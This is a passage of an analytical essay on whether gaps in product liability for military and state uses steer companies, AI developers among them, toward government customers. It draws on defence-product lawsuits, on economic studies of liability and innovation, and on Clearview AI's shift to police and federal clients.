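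The United States eventually paid, though no court ordered it to, and the Aegis manufacturers paid nothing. Iran had sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in February 1996. The court's *Settlement Agreement* sets aside $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. Families of wage earners were to receive $300,000 and the others $150,000, according to Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*.

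The product changed anyway. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify the displays and give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A Johns Hopkins University laboratory that advises the Navy had begun experiments on better large screens in 1987, the year before the shootdown. *APL's Contributions to Aegis Programs* (Wilkinson, 2001) describes how later rounds added commercial air corridors to the display. It does not link this work to the Vincennes, so the accident may have caused only some of the improvements. Still, once the Navy had a reason to want a safer design, it could order one without any threat of liability.

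### The Maverick and Patriot missiles

On 29 January 1991, during the Gulf War, a Maverick missile fired by an American aircraft hit a Marine Corps armoured vehicle near the Saudi-Kuwaiti border, killing six Marines. Their families sued the manufacturer, Hughes Aircraft, alleging that the missile had a manufacturing defect. They did not challenge its design, for which Boyle might have shielded the company from liability.

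In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), Judge Spencer Letts of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the suit anyway. He extended the contractor defence to manufacturing defects in advanced weapons with no civilian counterpart, partly because a trial would expose how they worked. He also argued that tort law should not apply to combat, where getting weapons to the front quickly matters more than perfect workmanship. That argument fitted the case badly, because Letts acknowledged in a footnote that, as far as anyone knew, manufacturers had built all the Gulf War equipment in peacetime.

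A federal court in New Jersey took a different view of manufacturing defects in 2013. According to the Congressional Research Service, it refused to apply the defence to an allegedly defective machine gun, because a mistake in production is not a policy choice by the government.

Hughes paid the Marines' families nothing. The Air Force told Letts that the Maverick remained an important weapon. Outsiders cannot tell whether Hughes changed how it built the missile.

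The state secrets privilege was another reason Letts dismissed the case. The families needed secret information to prove why the missile strayed, and Hughes needed it to argue that the pilot might have been at fault. Secrecy mattered even more in a later case about the Patriot, an air-defence system that helps its operators decide whether an approaching object is an enemy.

In April 2003 a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a U.S. Navy pilot, over Iraq. His widow sued the manufacturer, Raytheon, alleging that the system often mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles and that Raytheon knew it. Raytheon replied that the Army had known about the system's limits and accepted them, and that the operators had broken procedure, but it could not prove any of this without secret specifications and orders. In *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), Judge Richard Stearns of the U.S. District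 Court for the District of Massachusetts accepted that the widow could make out a case from public information, but he dismissed the suit because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without the secret material. Raytheon therefore did not have to prove the contractor defence.

### Agent Orange

American forces sprayed nearly 20 million gallons of herbicide over Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos between 1961 and 1971. Almost two-thirds of it was Agent Orange, which contained dioxin, a toxic by-product of manufacturing. Veterans blamed Agent Orange for cancer and other illnesses. The Feres doctrine stopped them from suing the government, so they sued the manufacturers.

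Seven companies, including Dow and Monsanto, settled veterans' claims over Agent Orange for $180 million on 7 May 1984, the day jury selection was due to begin. They denied liability, according to the Associated Press' *Agent Orange Plan Halves Vets' Payments*. With interest, the fund paid $197 million to about 52,000 veterans or their survivors, an average of about $3,800 each, according to a government history that the blog Agent Orange Zone (2016) reposted. The fund paid roughly half of the 105,000 claims it received.

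Veterans who had opted out of the 1984 Agent Orange settlement lost their cases in 1985, when the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that the government had known at least as much as the companies about the possible dangers. Other veterans fell ill after the settlement fund had run out. The Second Circuit let them sue because nobody had adequately represented them in 1984, as Majkowski and Aiosa (2010) explain in *Thirty Years of Agent Orange Litigation*. These veterans argued that the dioxin came from the companies' faulty manufacturing, not from anything the military had ordered, but the Second Circuit ruled in *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (2008) that the contractor defence barred their claims. On the same day, it upheld the dismissal of claims by Vietnamese nationals, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Vietnam Association for Victims of Agent Orange v.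 Dow Chemical Company* (2008).

Hercules and Thompson, the two manufacturers that failed to get their settlement costs back from the government, had paid more than $20 million. An appeals court ruled that they had paid voluntarily, because the contractor defence would have protected them completely. This reasoning was hard on the companies, which had settled four years before the Supreme Court recognised the defence in Boyle. A company may settle if it can't tell whether a court will protect it. A judge dissented in *Hercules Incorporated v. the United States*, arguing that the government should not escape the consequences of using a product it knew might be dangerous.

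The lawsuits did not take Agent Orange off the market. The military stopped using it in 1970, years before the veterans sued.

### 3M's combat earplugs

The Combat Arms earplug had two ends. One blocked as much noise as possible, while the other let a soldier hear speech but muffled gunfire. Aearo developed the plug, and 3M bought Aearo in 2008. Service members later alleged that the plug was too short to fit some ears properly, that it could loosen without the wearer noticing, and that Aearo had found the problem in its own tests in 2000. They blamed the plug for hearing loss and tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears.

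3M argued that the Army had asked for a shorter plug to fit the carrying case soldiers used. In July 2020 Judge Casey Rodgers, who oversaw the litigation in Florida, ruled before any trial that 3M could not use the contractor defence. Aearo had designed the plug itself, and no official had approved reasonably precise specifications for it. The request for a shorter plug did not count as such a specification.

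3M lost 10 of the 16 trials that followed, and juries awarded about $265 million in total. Aearo then filed for bankruptcy, which could have moved the remaining claims to another court, but a judge dismissed the filing in June 2023 because the company was not in financial distress. In August 2023, 3M agreed, without admitting liability, to settle roughly 250,000 claims for $6.01 billion, or about $24,000 a claim before lawyers' fees.

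In 2018, 3M paid the government $9.1 million to settle a whistleblower's allegation under the False Claims Act that the company had knowingly sold the military defective earplugs. Letts had argued in Bentzlin that tort law was not needed to punish contractors, because the government could cancel their contracts or prosecute them. In the earplug dispute, the injured service members obtained about 660 times as much as the government did.

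3M stopped selling this version of the earplug in 2015, before the wave of injury suits, so those suits can't be why it left the market.

### Firefighting foam

Firefighting foam is a less clear example of a commercial product, because the Navy had issued a specification for it. Military bases and civilian airports used the foam to smother burning fuel, and federal rules required the airports to stock foam that met the military standard. It contained PFAS, chemicals that hardly break down and that researchers have linked to some cancers. The chemicals seeped into drinking water. Water suppliers, states and firefighters sued the manufacturers.

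Judge Gergel refused to grant 3M the contractor defence in 2022, but unlike Rodgers, he did not rule it out, so the company could still have put it to a jury. Instead, 3M settled with public water suppliers in June 2023, the month the first trial was due to begin, agreeing to pay them up to $12.5 billion over 13 years.

DuPont, Chemours and Corteva agreed to pay a combined $1.185 billion, Tyco $750 million and BASF $316.5 million. These settlements pay for testing and treating water, not for the illnesses people blame on PFAS. They also cover PFAS from other sources, such as factories, so only part of the money relates to military sales.

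3M announced in 2000 that it would phase out the main PFAS chemical in its foam, after discussions with the Environmental Protection Agency and long before most of these suits. Other companies continued to supply the military. In 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to stop using PFAS foam by October 2024, but allowed it to extend the deadline.

### Which of these products does an AI model resemble?

| Product | Who designed it | Who sued | What the makers paid |
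|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Contractors, for the Navy's warships | Families of Iranian civilians | Nothing |
| Maverick missile | Hughes, for combat only | Families of US Marines | Nothing |
| Agent Orange | The military, by mixing two commercial weedkillers | US veterans and Vietnamese civilians | $180 million to the veterans |
| Combat Arms earplug | Aearo, without an approved government specification | US service members and veterans | $6.01 billion |
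| Firefighting foam | Each manufacturer, within the Navy's specification | Mainly water suppliers, states and firefighters | Up to $12.5 billion from 3M and about $2.25 billion from others |

Courts gave the most protection to weapons built for combat and the least to products that companies designed themselves and could also sell to civilians. But the weapons were also secret, and each accident produced few claimants. Anyone could examine the earplug, and so many people had used it that lawyers could afford years of litigation. Five disputes are too few to show which difference mattered most, though the machine gun case suggests that being made for the military is not enough on its own to secure protection.

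A general-purpose AI model most resembles the earplug. The developer designs it, tests it privately and sells much the same product to companies, consumers and armies. Plaintiffs could use its internal test results as evidence, as they did with Aearo's. Suppose an army hospital uses a commercial model to summarise medical records, and the model repeatedly leaves out drug allergies. The injured soldiers would have an unclassified product to examine and many similar cases to compare. Feres would keep them from suing the Army, so the developer would be their obvious target.

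If the same model helps to choose targets, it is still a commercial product, but the evidence about how it failed may be as secret as the Patriot's specifications, and the injured people may live in a country at war with the United States. A custom system that identifies aircraft would resemble Aegis even more closely.

Hencely makes the older weapons cases a less reliable guide, because Koohi and part of Bentzlin extended the combatant activities exception to contractors. A court applying state law might still agree with Reinhardt that nobody owes a duty of care to the targets of military fire. If it didn't, the makers of a system like Aegis would have to rely on Boyle, which would probably cover the features the Navy had approved. Hughes would find it harder to defeat a claim that a missile was badly made.

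The state secrets privilege survives Hencely, and it can protect a commercial model as easily as a custom weapon. But only the government can invoke it, and a developer deciding whether to accept a military contract can't know whether officials will do so years later. It would therefore be unwise to count on the privilege to save money.

### Did liability move any company into or out of defence work?

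These disputes are much better evidence that victims went uncompensated than that companies moved into different markets. The families of the Marines and of Lieutenant White got nothing from the manufacturers, and neither did the Vietnamese claimants. None of the disputes shows a company taking up defence work because the law protected it.

The timing counts against that explanation. Wilkinson recounts that the Pentagon approved the development of Aegis in 1969 and that the first Aegis cruiser went to sea in 1983. Hughes was making Mavericks in the 1970s. These companies accepted the work years before Boyle, without knowing whether the Supreme Court would ever recognise a contractor defence. They had some protection, because some lower courts already shielded contractors and the government could promise indemnity. The makers of Agent Orange had less choice, because the government ordered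 it under the Defense Production Act, which lets officials require companies to accept defence contracts.

Letts predicted in Bentzlin that liability could make some equipment so expensive that manufacturers would refuse to make it, but he named no manufacturer that had done so. The earplug litigation is a better test of his prediction, because 3M lost the defence and then paid billions. It kept selling headsets to the armed forces. 3M had sold its body armour and helmet business in January 2020, but that was before Rodgers ruled, and the sale did not include the earplug.

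3M's withdrawal from PFAS is the closest thing to a market exit caused by liability. In December 2022, three months after Gergel's ruling and with thousands of lawsuits pending, the company announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025. The Pentagon regards some of these chemicals as critical for equipment such as batteries and electronics, so the litigation may have helped cause the Pentagon to lose a supplier. But 3M emphasised tightening regulation, and it left the civilian and military markets together. Kidde-Fenwal, a fire-protection company, filed for bankruptcy in 2023 because of foam lawsuits, but it had sold its foam business a decade earlier.

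Lawsuits are poor evidence of whether liability kept companies out of defence work or legal protection drew them in. A company isn't sued over a weapon it declined to build, and a supplier has no reason to explain in court why it bid. Still, the earplug settlement shows that selling to the military can be expensive for a supplier. The armed forces gave a single design to a very large number of people and exposed them to gunfire, so one alleged flaw produced a quarter of a million claims.

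## Does liability measurably change what companies develop?

Court records can't show which products companies decided not to build, so economists compare patents, clinical trials or research spending in a field where liability changed with the same measure in a similar field where it didn't. If the two fields were growing at the same pace beforehand, a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to the change in liability.

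Studies of liability's effect on innovation have produced mixed results, and in some of them liability increased research. Many people, however, expect liability to reduce innovation. In 1990 the business scholar Michael Porter called American product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Ball takes a similar view in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, and adds that ride-hailing companies designed their business partly to minimise tort liability.

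### Safer products and riskier ones

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a small model to explain how it could do either. A company already sells one technology and is deciding how hard to work on a new one. Let H be what an injury costs the company on average, including legal bills and damage to its reputation. If the cost of research rises with the square of its chance of success, the company's best choice is

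Research effort = extra profit from new technology + (old risk of injury − new risk of injury) × H

Suppose the new technology would add 0.2 to profit, on the model's scale, but raise the risk of injury by 0.1. Research effort is 0.1 if H is 1 and falls to zero if H doubles. If the new technology would instead lower the risk by 0.1, the same doubling raises effort from 0.3 to 0.4. A technology vastly more profitable than the old one gets developed in almost any case, so liability matters most for modest improvements.

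In this model, a shield on state uses lowers H, which makes a company more willing to develop a riskier weapon and less willing to develop a safer one.

The oldest large study, Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), fits the model. It compared large American manufacturers' liability costs with their research intensity, which is research spending relative to the size of the business. Companies with higher liability costs did more research, except at very high costs, where the relationship reversed. At the sample average, liability raised research intensity by an estimated 15%. The link was stronger for research into products than into manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to make their designs safer. But the data compare different companies at about the same time, so the research may be causing the liability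 costs. An inventive company may pay more for liability insurance because its products are new.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) avoids some of that problem by following 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Mass litigation over a type of device lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the sued companies became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product of the same type. Competitors selling that type also slowed down, though by less. The slowdown did not spread to other types of device, even closely related ones, and it ended soon after the litigation did. The companies did not patent less, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

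If AI companies behave similarly, a developer facing lawsuits over companion chatbots would delay its next companion chatbot rather than switch from consumer products to military ones.

### When suppliers leave a market

Companies sometimes leave a market entirely, and the best evidence comes from medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant and earned a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

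In January 1993 DuPont wrote to customers that it would stop selling materials for permanent implants, citing "unpredictable and excessive costs". Galasso and Luo reproduce the letter in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*. Other large suppliers also left. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest demanded an indemnity and proof that the buyer could afford to honour it.

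To measure the effect on new implants, Galasso and Luo sorted American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into nearly 2,700 narrow classes. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures had started the lawsuits. If the remaining implant classes had kept pace with other devices, they would have averaged about 1.54 patents each per year after 1990. They averaged about 0.98, or 36% fewer.

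Implant patents might also have fallen because patients lost faith in implants or because implant makers feared being sued themselves. To check this, the economists compared American companies with foreign ones, which faced the same American liability law when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy materials elsewhere. American companies' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign companies, so the shortage of materials probably caused much of the decline.

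The steering claim requires research to move from one use to another, and this study comes closest to measuring such a move. Some companies patented both implants and other medical devices, so they could have switched researchers from one to the other. Galasso and Luo estimate that switching explains at most 17% of the measured fall. Liability mostly reduced implant research rather than moving it to other devices, although the study could not follow researchers who left medical devices entirely.

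Research on the materials themselves did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny share of sales. This supports the view that a liability shield has little effect on AI capability research, since revenue from a model's other uses can fund it.

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI suppliers could retreat in the same way if harms are hard to predict and the small companies that build on their technology are likely to go bankrupt. Goldman had a similar worry about the Garcia ruling. But DuPont gave up a market worth almost nothing to it. For a developer with hundreds of millions of consumer users, the easiest market to give up might be the military. A shield may therefore do more to keep such a company in military work than to draw it away from consumer work.

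### Do shields bring products back?

In 1998, Congress tried to end implant makers' shortage of materials by exempting suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo treat this as an illustration rather than a precise estimate, since much else changed in those years.

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein 2004) studied three American policies that made vaccines against certain diseases more profitable. In 1986 Congress protected manufacturers of childhood vaccines from lawsuits by creating a compensation fund for people the vaccines injured. In 1991 federal officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination in full. New clinical trials of vaccines for the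 affected diseases rose 2.5-fold relative to trials of vaccines for unaffected diseases.

That number is a poor measure of a liability shield's effect, because it combines all three policies and two of them worked by increasing sales. Finkelstein's yearly counts suggest that the shield had mixed results. Among the vaccines covered by the 1986 fund, trials increased substantially for whooping cough and for diphtheria and tetanus, but not for polio or for measles, mumps and rubella. Trials increased for both vaccines covered by the other two policies. Finkelstein found no rise in animal testing or patents. Her data on those earlier stages are weaker, but the pattern suggests that companies took existing ideas to trial more readily without doing more basic research.

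The evidence from small aircraft is also mixed. American manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, conclude that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, which by their estimate raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Liability probably did not cause the whole fall in sales, since the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and high interest rates.

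In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which generally protects the manufacturer of a small aircraft from suits over accidents once the aircraft is 18 years old. Cessna had stopped making small propeller planes in the 1980s, blaming liability. Its chief executive had promised to resume production if Congress changed the law, and the company did. But the industry's output stayed below its 1970s level and prices kept rising, according to the encyclopedia entry *General Aviation Revitalization Act*.

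Cessna said it left the propeller market because of liability. While it was out of that market, it mainly moved on to other civilian customers, concentrating on business jets and larger turboprops.

### When the customer can't be sued

Shielding customers from liability can also change what their suppliers develop. Many American states cap the damages injured patients can win for pain and suffering. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) used data from 1985 to 2005 and found that medical device patenting was about 14% lower where a state had such a cap. The effect was strongest in surgery, orthopaedics and other specialities in which patients often sue, and small in fields with few claims, such as dentistry. The caps had no measurable effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, which makes it less likely that these states were becoming less inventive overall.

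The explanation is that doctors buy some devices to protect themselves from lawsuits. When they have less to fear, they want fewer of these devices, so inventors develop fewer. The loss was less serious than the percentage suggests, because the caps did not seem to affect the most valuable patents.

An army that nobody can sue has even less to fear from lawsuits than a doctor whose liability is capped, and so has less reason to pay for software that flags an outdated target record. This would help explain Larry Lewis's remark that militaries rarely ask for harm-prevention features. The parallel is imperfect because patients can go elsewhere and doctors worry about their reputations, while an army may want accurate targeting for purely military reasons.

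Shielding manufacturers from liability can make their customers more careful. Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) compared aircraft on either side of the 18-year age limit for suing the manufacturer. Once owners could no longer expect to sue, the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier, so the improvement must have come from pilots and owners.

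That benefit depends on who gets hurt. A pilot who skips maintenance may die in the crash, but an officer who approves a strike using a faulty AI system is usually far away from the people it kills, and they have no claim against the officer's government. Shielding the supplier of such a system is therefore unlikely to make its user more careful in the way the aviation law did.

### What government contracts do

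Governments also influence research by paying for it. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) collected data on nearly all of China's facial recognition companies and their police contracts. A contract typically gives a company access to surveillance video, which it can use to train its software. The economists classed a contract as data-rich if the local authorities had bought more high-resolution cameras than the median across contract locations, and as data-scarce if they had bought fewer.

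Companies that won data-rich contracts went on to develop about two more commercial products over three years than companies that won data-scarce ones, and more government software as well. The two groups had produced software at similar rates beforehand, so the companies with data-rich contracts were probably not just better at developing it.

In China, government data seems to have increased companies' work for both the police and commercial customers. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang tentatively suggests that companies didn't have to choose between the two because the same algorithm could serve both. A liability shield can draw a company away from consumer work only if shielded work and consumer work compete for something scarce, such as engineers.

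The result might not carry over to American military work, because a developer usually can't put a model trained on classified intelligence into a shopping app. The comparison also leaves out companies with no police contract, so it measures the value of the data rather than the full effect of working for the police.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, examined government research funding more broadly, using data on industries in rich countries and on individual French companies. Governments may fund industries that were about to grow anyway, which would exaggerate the effect of the funding. The economists therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and strategy than on an industry's commercial prospects. They found that a 10% increase in government-financed research raised the amount of research that companies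 paid for themselves by 5% to 6%, and also raised private research in the same industry in other countries.

Defence money attracts private money, which is part of what the steering claim predicts. But it does so without any difference in liability, and the private research may be for civilian products.

### Comparing the sizes

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Moore | Liability costs, at the average for large US manufacturers | Research intensity 15% higher |
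| Galasso and Luo, implants | Mass lawsuits against suppliers of materials | Implant patents 36% lower |
| Galasso and Luo, lawsuits | Mass lawsuits against device makers | New applications about 40% less likely in the same category; no fall in patents |
| Galasso and Luo, caps | Lower liability for doctors | Device patents about 14% lower |
| Finkelstein | Three vaccine policies, including one liability shield | Clinical trials up 2.5-fold |
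| Beraja and colleagues | More government data with a police contract | About two more commercial products in three years |
| Moretti and colleagues | 10% more government-financed research | Private research 5% to 6% higher |

Most of these results are in different units, such as patents, clinical trials and pieces of registered software. Only Viscusi and Moore's result and Moretti and colleagues' are roughly comparable, because both concern private research spending. A government would have to increase its research funding by 25% to 30% to raise private research by the 15% that Viscusi and Moore attribute to liability. This estimate holds only if the companies' sales stay the same, and it compares manufacturers in the 1980s with a much wider group. It also hardly supports the steering claim, because in Viscusi and Moore's data more research was associated with liability, not with protection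 from it.

Per dollar, government funding appears to increase private research more than expected revenue does, but the two are not directly comparable. Finkelstein estimated that companies invest about 6 cents a year in developing a vaccine for each extra dollar of annual revenue they expect from it. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, used an estimate somewhat lower than Moretti and colleagues' to calculate that the $70 billion the United States spent on defence research in 2004 brought in about the same amount of private research. Companies must spend research funding on research, while revenue from sales also has to cover production, marketing and profit.

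A liability shield is worth at most the liability costs it removes. DuPont's legal bills were thousands of times its revenue from the product, which was enough to decide whether it stayed in the market. If a company expects to lose a few per cent of its revenue to lawsuits, the size of the contract probably matters much more than the shield.

### Would the results carry over to AI?

None of the liability studies covers AI, and recent work on AI liability is mostly theoretical. In Chen's model, making companies pay more than the harm their AI products cause can benefit society even if it reduces research, because it discourages them from giving the products too much autonomy. Regulation can work better for harms too large for any company to pay. In a 2026 article, Ramakrishnan argues that liability can be "actively perverse" for developers of the most advanced models, since society relies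 on those developers to discover the dangers. If companies avoid safety research for fear of creating evidence for plaintiffs, the damage would be hard to detect by counting patents or products.

The implant study is a good guide only if AI companies expect liability to cost them a lot compared with what a product earns. That doesn't seem to be true of the largest developers yet. The chatbot suits filed so far would probably cost OpenAI little per user, which makes it more like the manufacturers with low or moderate liability costs, who did more research as liability rose. A start-up selling a companion app to a few thousand teenagers could be closer to DuPont's position, because one lost case might cost more than the start-up will ever earn.

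Damages caps affected medical device patents mostly after five years, while vaccine companies started more trials within about a year. AI companies can change a product in days, so they might respond to a court ruling much faster. Most of their products also don't need a regulator's approval, so economists have no public list of applications to count.

To test the steering claim, a study of liability and AI research would have to record who the customers were. The implant study compares one group of medical devices with another, and the vaccine study compares diseases. Viscusi and Moore measure how much research companies do but don't measure whom it is for. Beraja and colleagues separate government software from commercial software, but the police contracts they compare differ in data rather than liability. Moretti and colleagues show that private research follows defence funding, but not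 that it moves away from consumer products.

A proper test needs a legal change that affects liability for state uses but not consumer liability. The Supreme Court's April 2026 decision in Hencely may be one, because it exposed military contractors to more lawsuits over their work in war zones. If the steering claim is right, companies that sell the military ordinary commercial products should have become less eager for military work than companies whose designs the government specifies in detail. Economists could compare the two groups' bids before and after the ruling, but they would have to account for changes in defence budgets, which could easily be large enough to hide the effect.

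## Are AI companies moving toward state uses because of the legal gap?

No economist has measured whether liability moves AI companies from private customers to public ones, but Clearview AI made that move after people sued it. The company copies photographs of faces from websites and uses them to identify strangers. In 2020 it promised to stop selling its software to private companies but kept selling it to police. An Illinois law had made selling to private customers legally risky while exempting work for public bodies.

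### Clearview AI and the Illinois exemption

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to notify people and get their written consent before it collects a faceprint, a set of measurements that identifies a face. Anyone whose faceprint a company takes without consent can sue without proving further injury, for $1,000 if the violation was careless or $5,000 if it was deliberate or reckless. The Act does not apply to contractors while they work for a state agency or a local government.

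Clearview could not practically ask billions of people for consent. If one million Illinois residents had each won $1,000, Clearview would have owed $1 billion. The company was worth about $225 million, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*.

At the start of 2020, hundreds of police departments used Clearview's software, and the Air Force had just signed a $50,000 contract with the company. Reporters also found thousands of companies using the software, including Bank of America, Macy's, Walmart and the National Basketball Association, according to The Verge Today. That May, Clearview promised in court papers to drop its private customers as it tried to avoid an injunction in an Illinois class action.

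The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups filed a separate suit later that month, which Clearview settled in 2022 without admitting fault. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* sorts Clearview's possible customers as follows.

| Customer | Access to the database | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies and individuals, nationwide | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Permanently, unless the law changes |
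| Private companies in Illinois | Banned, even within those exceptions | Five years |
| Illinois state and local agencies, including police | Banned | Five years |
| Agencies of other states | Allowed | No limit |
| Federal agencies, including those in Illinois | Allowed | No limit |

Clause 1 contains the nationwide ban and clause 2 the five-year Illinois bans. Clause 3 confirms that Clearview may work for everyone else. The Act's exemption mentions only state agencies and local governments, which may be why the settlement explicitly allows Clearview to sell to federal agencies.

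Clause 6 required Clearview to delete the faceprints it had made while it still served private customers. Clearview could then make them again from the same photographs, as long as it was operating under one of the Act's exemptions, which it stated it already was. So although Clearview had infringed the Act by building the database, it could lawfully rebuild it for the police.

Clearview has since sold to a growing list of federal agencies. Biometric Update's *Clearview betting on political ties to grow federal contracts* lists contracts of $2.3 million with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), $1.1 million with the investigations branch of Homeland Security and $335,000 with the FBI. ICE later signed another contract worth $9.2 million, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). In February 2026, Customs and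 Border Protection bought a year's access for $225,000 (BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security*). A month later, an Army special forces command ordered five licences for $78,750, under an award that could reach $339,415 (Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem*). The six contracts total about $13.5 million over several years, so the federal government is a market still open to Clearview, but not yet a large one.

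This case has limits, but it is better evidence for the steering claim than anything in the history of missiles and earplugs. The company noticed that the law treated two groups of customers differently, and it kept only the group that the law favoured.

Clearview was already selling widely to police before anyone sued it, and it would probably have continued without the lawsuits. The litigation seems to have ended its sales to private customers instead. Clearview gave up those customers two years before the settlement, so the settlement can't have been the cause, but the earlier Illinois suit probably was.

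The Act also differs from the rest of the law on state uses because it makes collecting data unlawful in itself. Clearview therefore owed money for every face it collected, even if its software never misidentified anyone, whereas a developer of targeting software pays only if somebody is hurt and can prove why. A court order forbidding private sales is also a much stronger constraint than a difference in expected damages, because a company can't make up for a ban by charging more.

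Facebook responded differently to the same Act. It paid $650 million to settle a suit over faceprints and announced that it would cut back its use of facial recognition, according to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*. It did not start selling the technology to police. Like DuPont with its implant materials, Facebook had plenty of other business and could stop. Clearview had one product, and government agencies were the only large group of customers it had left.

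Working for the government did not free Clearview from a class action over its past conduct. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that would have given class members a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million. A court rejected the deal in July 2026 and reopened the suit, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*.

### How much do the largest developers earn from the state?

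The companies that make the most capable general models have little in common with Clearview. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototype AI agents for military work. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $200 million every 26 hours.

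If a liability shield had saved Anthropic $200 million in damages, the full value of the agreement, the savings would have equaled about 0.3% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Savings that small can affect whether the company takes the military contract, as in the hypothetical margin example, but they give it little reason to move engineers from its other work.

Government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). This is partly because of the company's quarrel with the Pentagon, but the share would have been small anyway. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion in August, more than seven times its level at the end of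 2025, which was therefore about $9 billion. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in a single year, it would have supplied around 2% of that $9 billion.

Palantir is the opposite case. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on Palantir's Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it first budgeted in 2024, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a report by Toh and Ayoub (2026) for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. In 2025 the Army also gave Palantir a contract worth up to $10 billion for data and AI tools.

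| Company | Size of the business | Government work |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Valued at about $225 million | ICE contract of $9.2 million |
| Anthropic | Revenue of $16.8 billion in one quarter of 2026 | Pentagon agreement of up to $200 million |
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue of at most about $43 billion in August 2026 | Pentagon agreement of up to $200 million |
| Palantir | Revenue of about $2.9 billion in 2024, a little over half of it from governments | Army contract of up to $10 billion; Maven |

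The largest awards in the table are ceilings, and the government may spend far less. Even so, a modest difference in liability could matter more to Palantir than to Anthropic. But Palantir started in 2003 with money from the CIA's venture capital fund, and it sold to intelligence agencies before it built up a business with private companies. It has since moved toward commercial customers, so it did not turn to the state to escape consumers' lawsuits.

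A small contract can also lead to a large one. Toh and Ayoub put the potential cost of AI-related programmes for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis at more than $75 billion. A developer might accept a $200 million trial, and some legal risk with it, for a chance at part of that. The largest developers may therefore care more about defence than their current revenue from it suggests, though the size of the budget would then be attracting them rather than the legal gap.

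### What companies tell investors about liability

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to tell investors about its risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic takes liability to its customers and users seriously. It warns that the caps on damages in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" when an AI agent works alone for days with access to a customer's systems and deletes data or moves money. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the company doesn't know whether courts will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else. Anthropic also discloses that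 people have used its models in ways that could lead to self-harm or violence. It thinks the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophe.

So Anthropic has noticed its exposure in the commercial market, as the steering claim requires. But it describes the federal government as a further source of risk, warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could make commercial customers delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Neither Nolan nor the Free Press Journal reports any suggestion that the company would owe less for harm done through government work.

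That omission is only weak evidence against the steering claim. Lawyers write this part of a prospectus to list risks, and a legal advantage in a market that brings in under 1% of revenue would hardly be worth mentioning. A company that depends on the state would have more reason to discuss such an advantage. According to Deccan Chronicle, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors that good relations with government agencies were critical to its business, but that warning is mostly about rockets and satellites.

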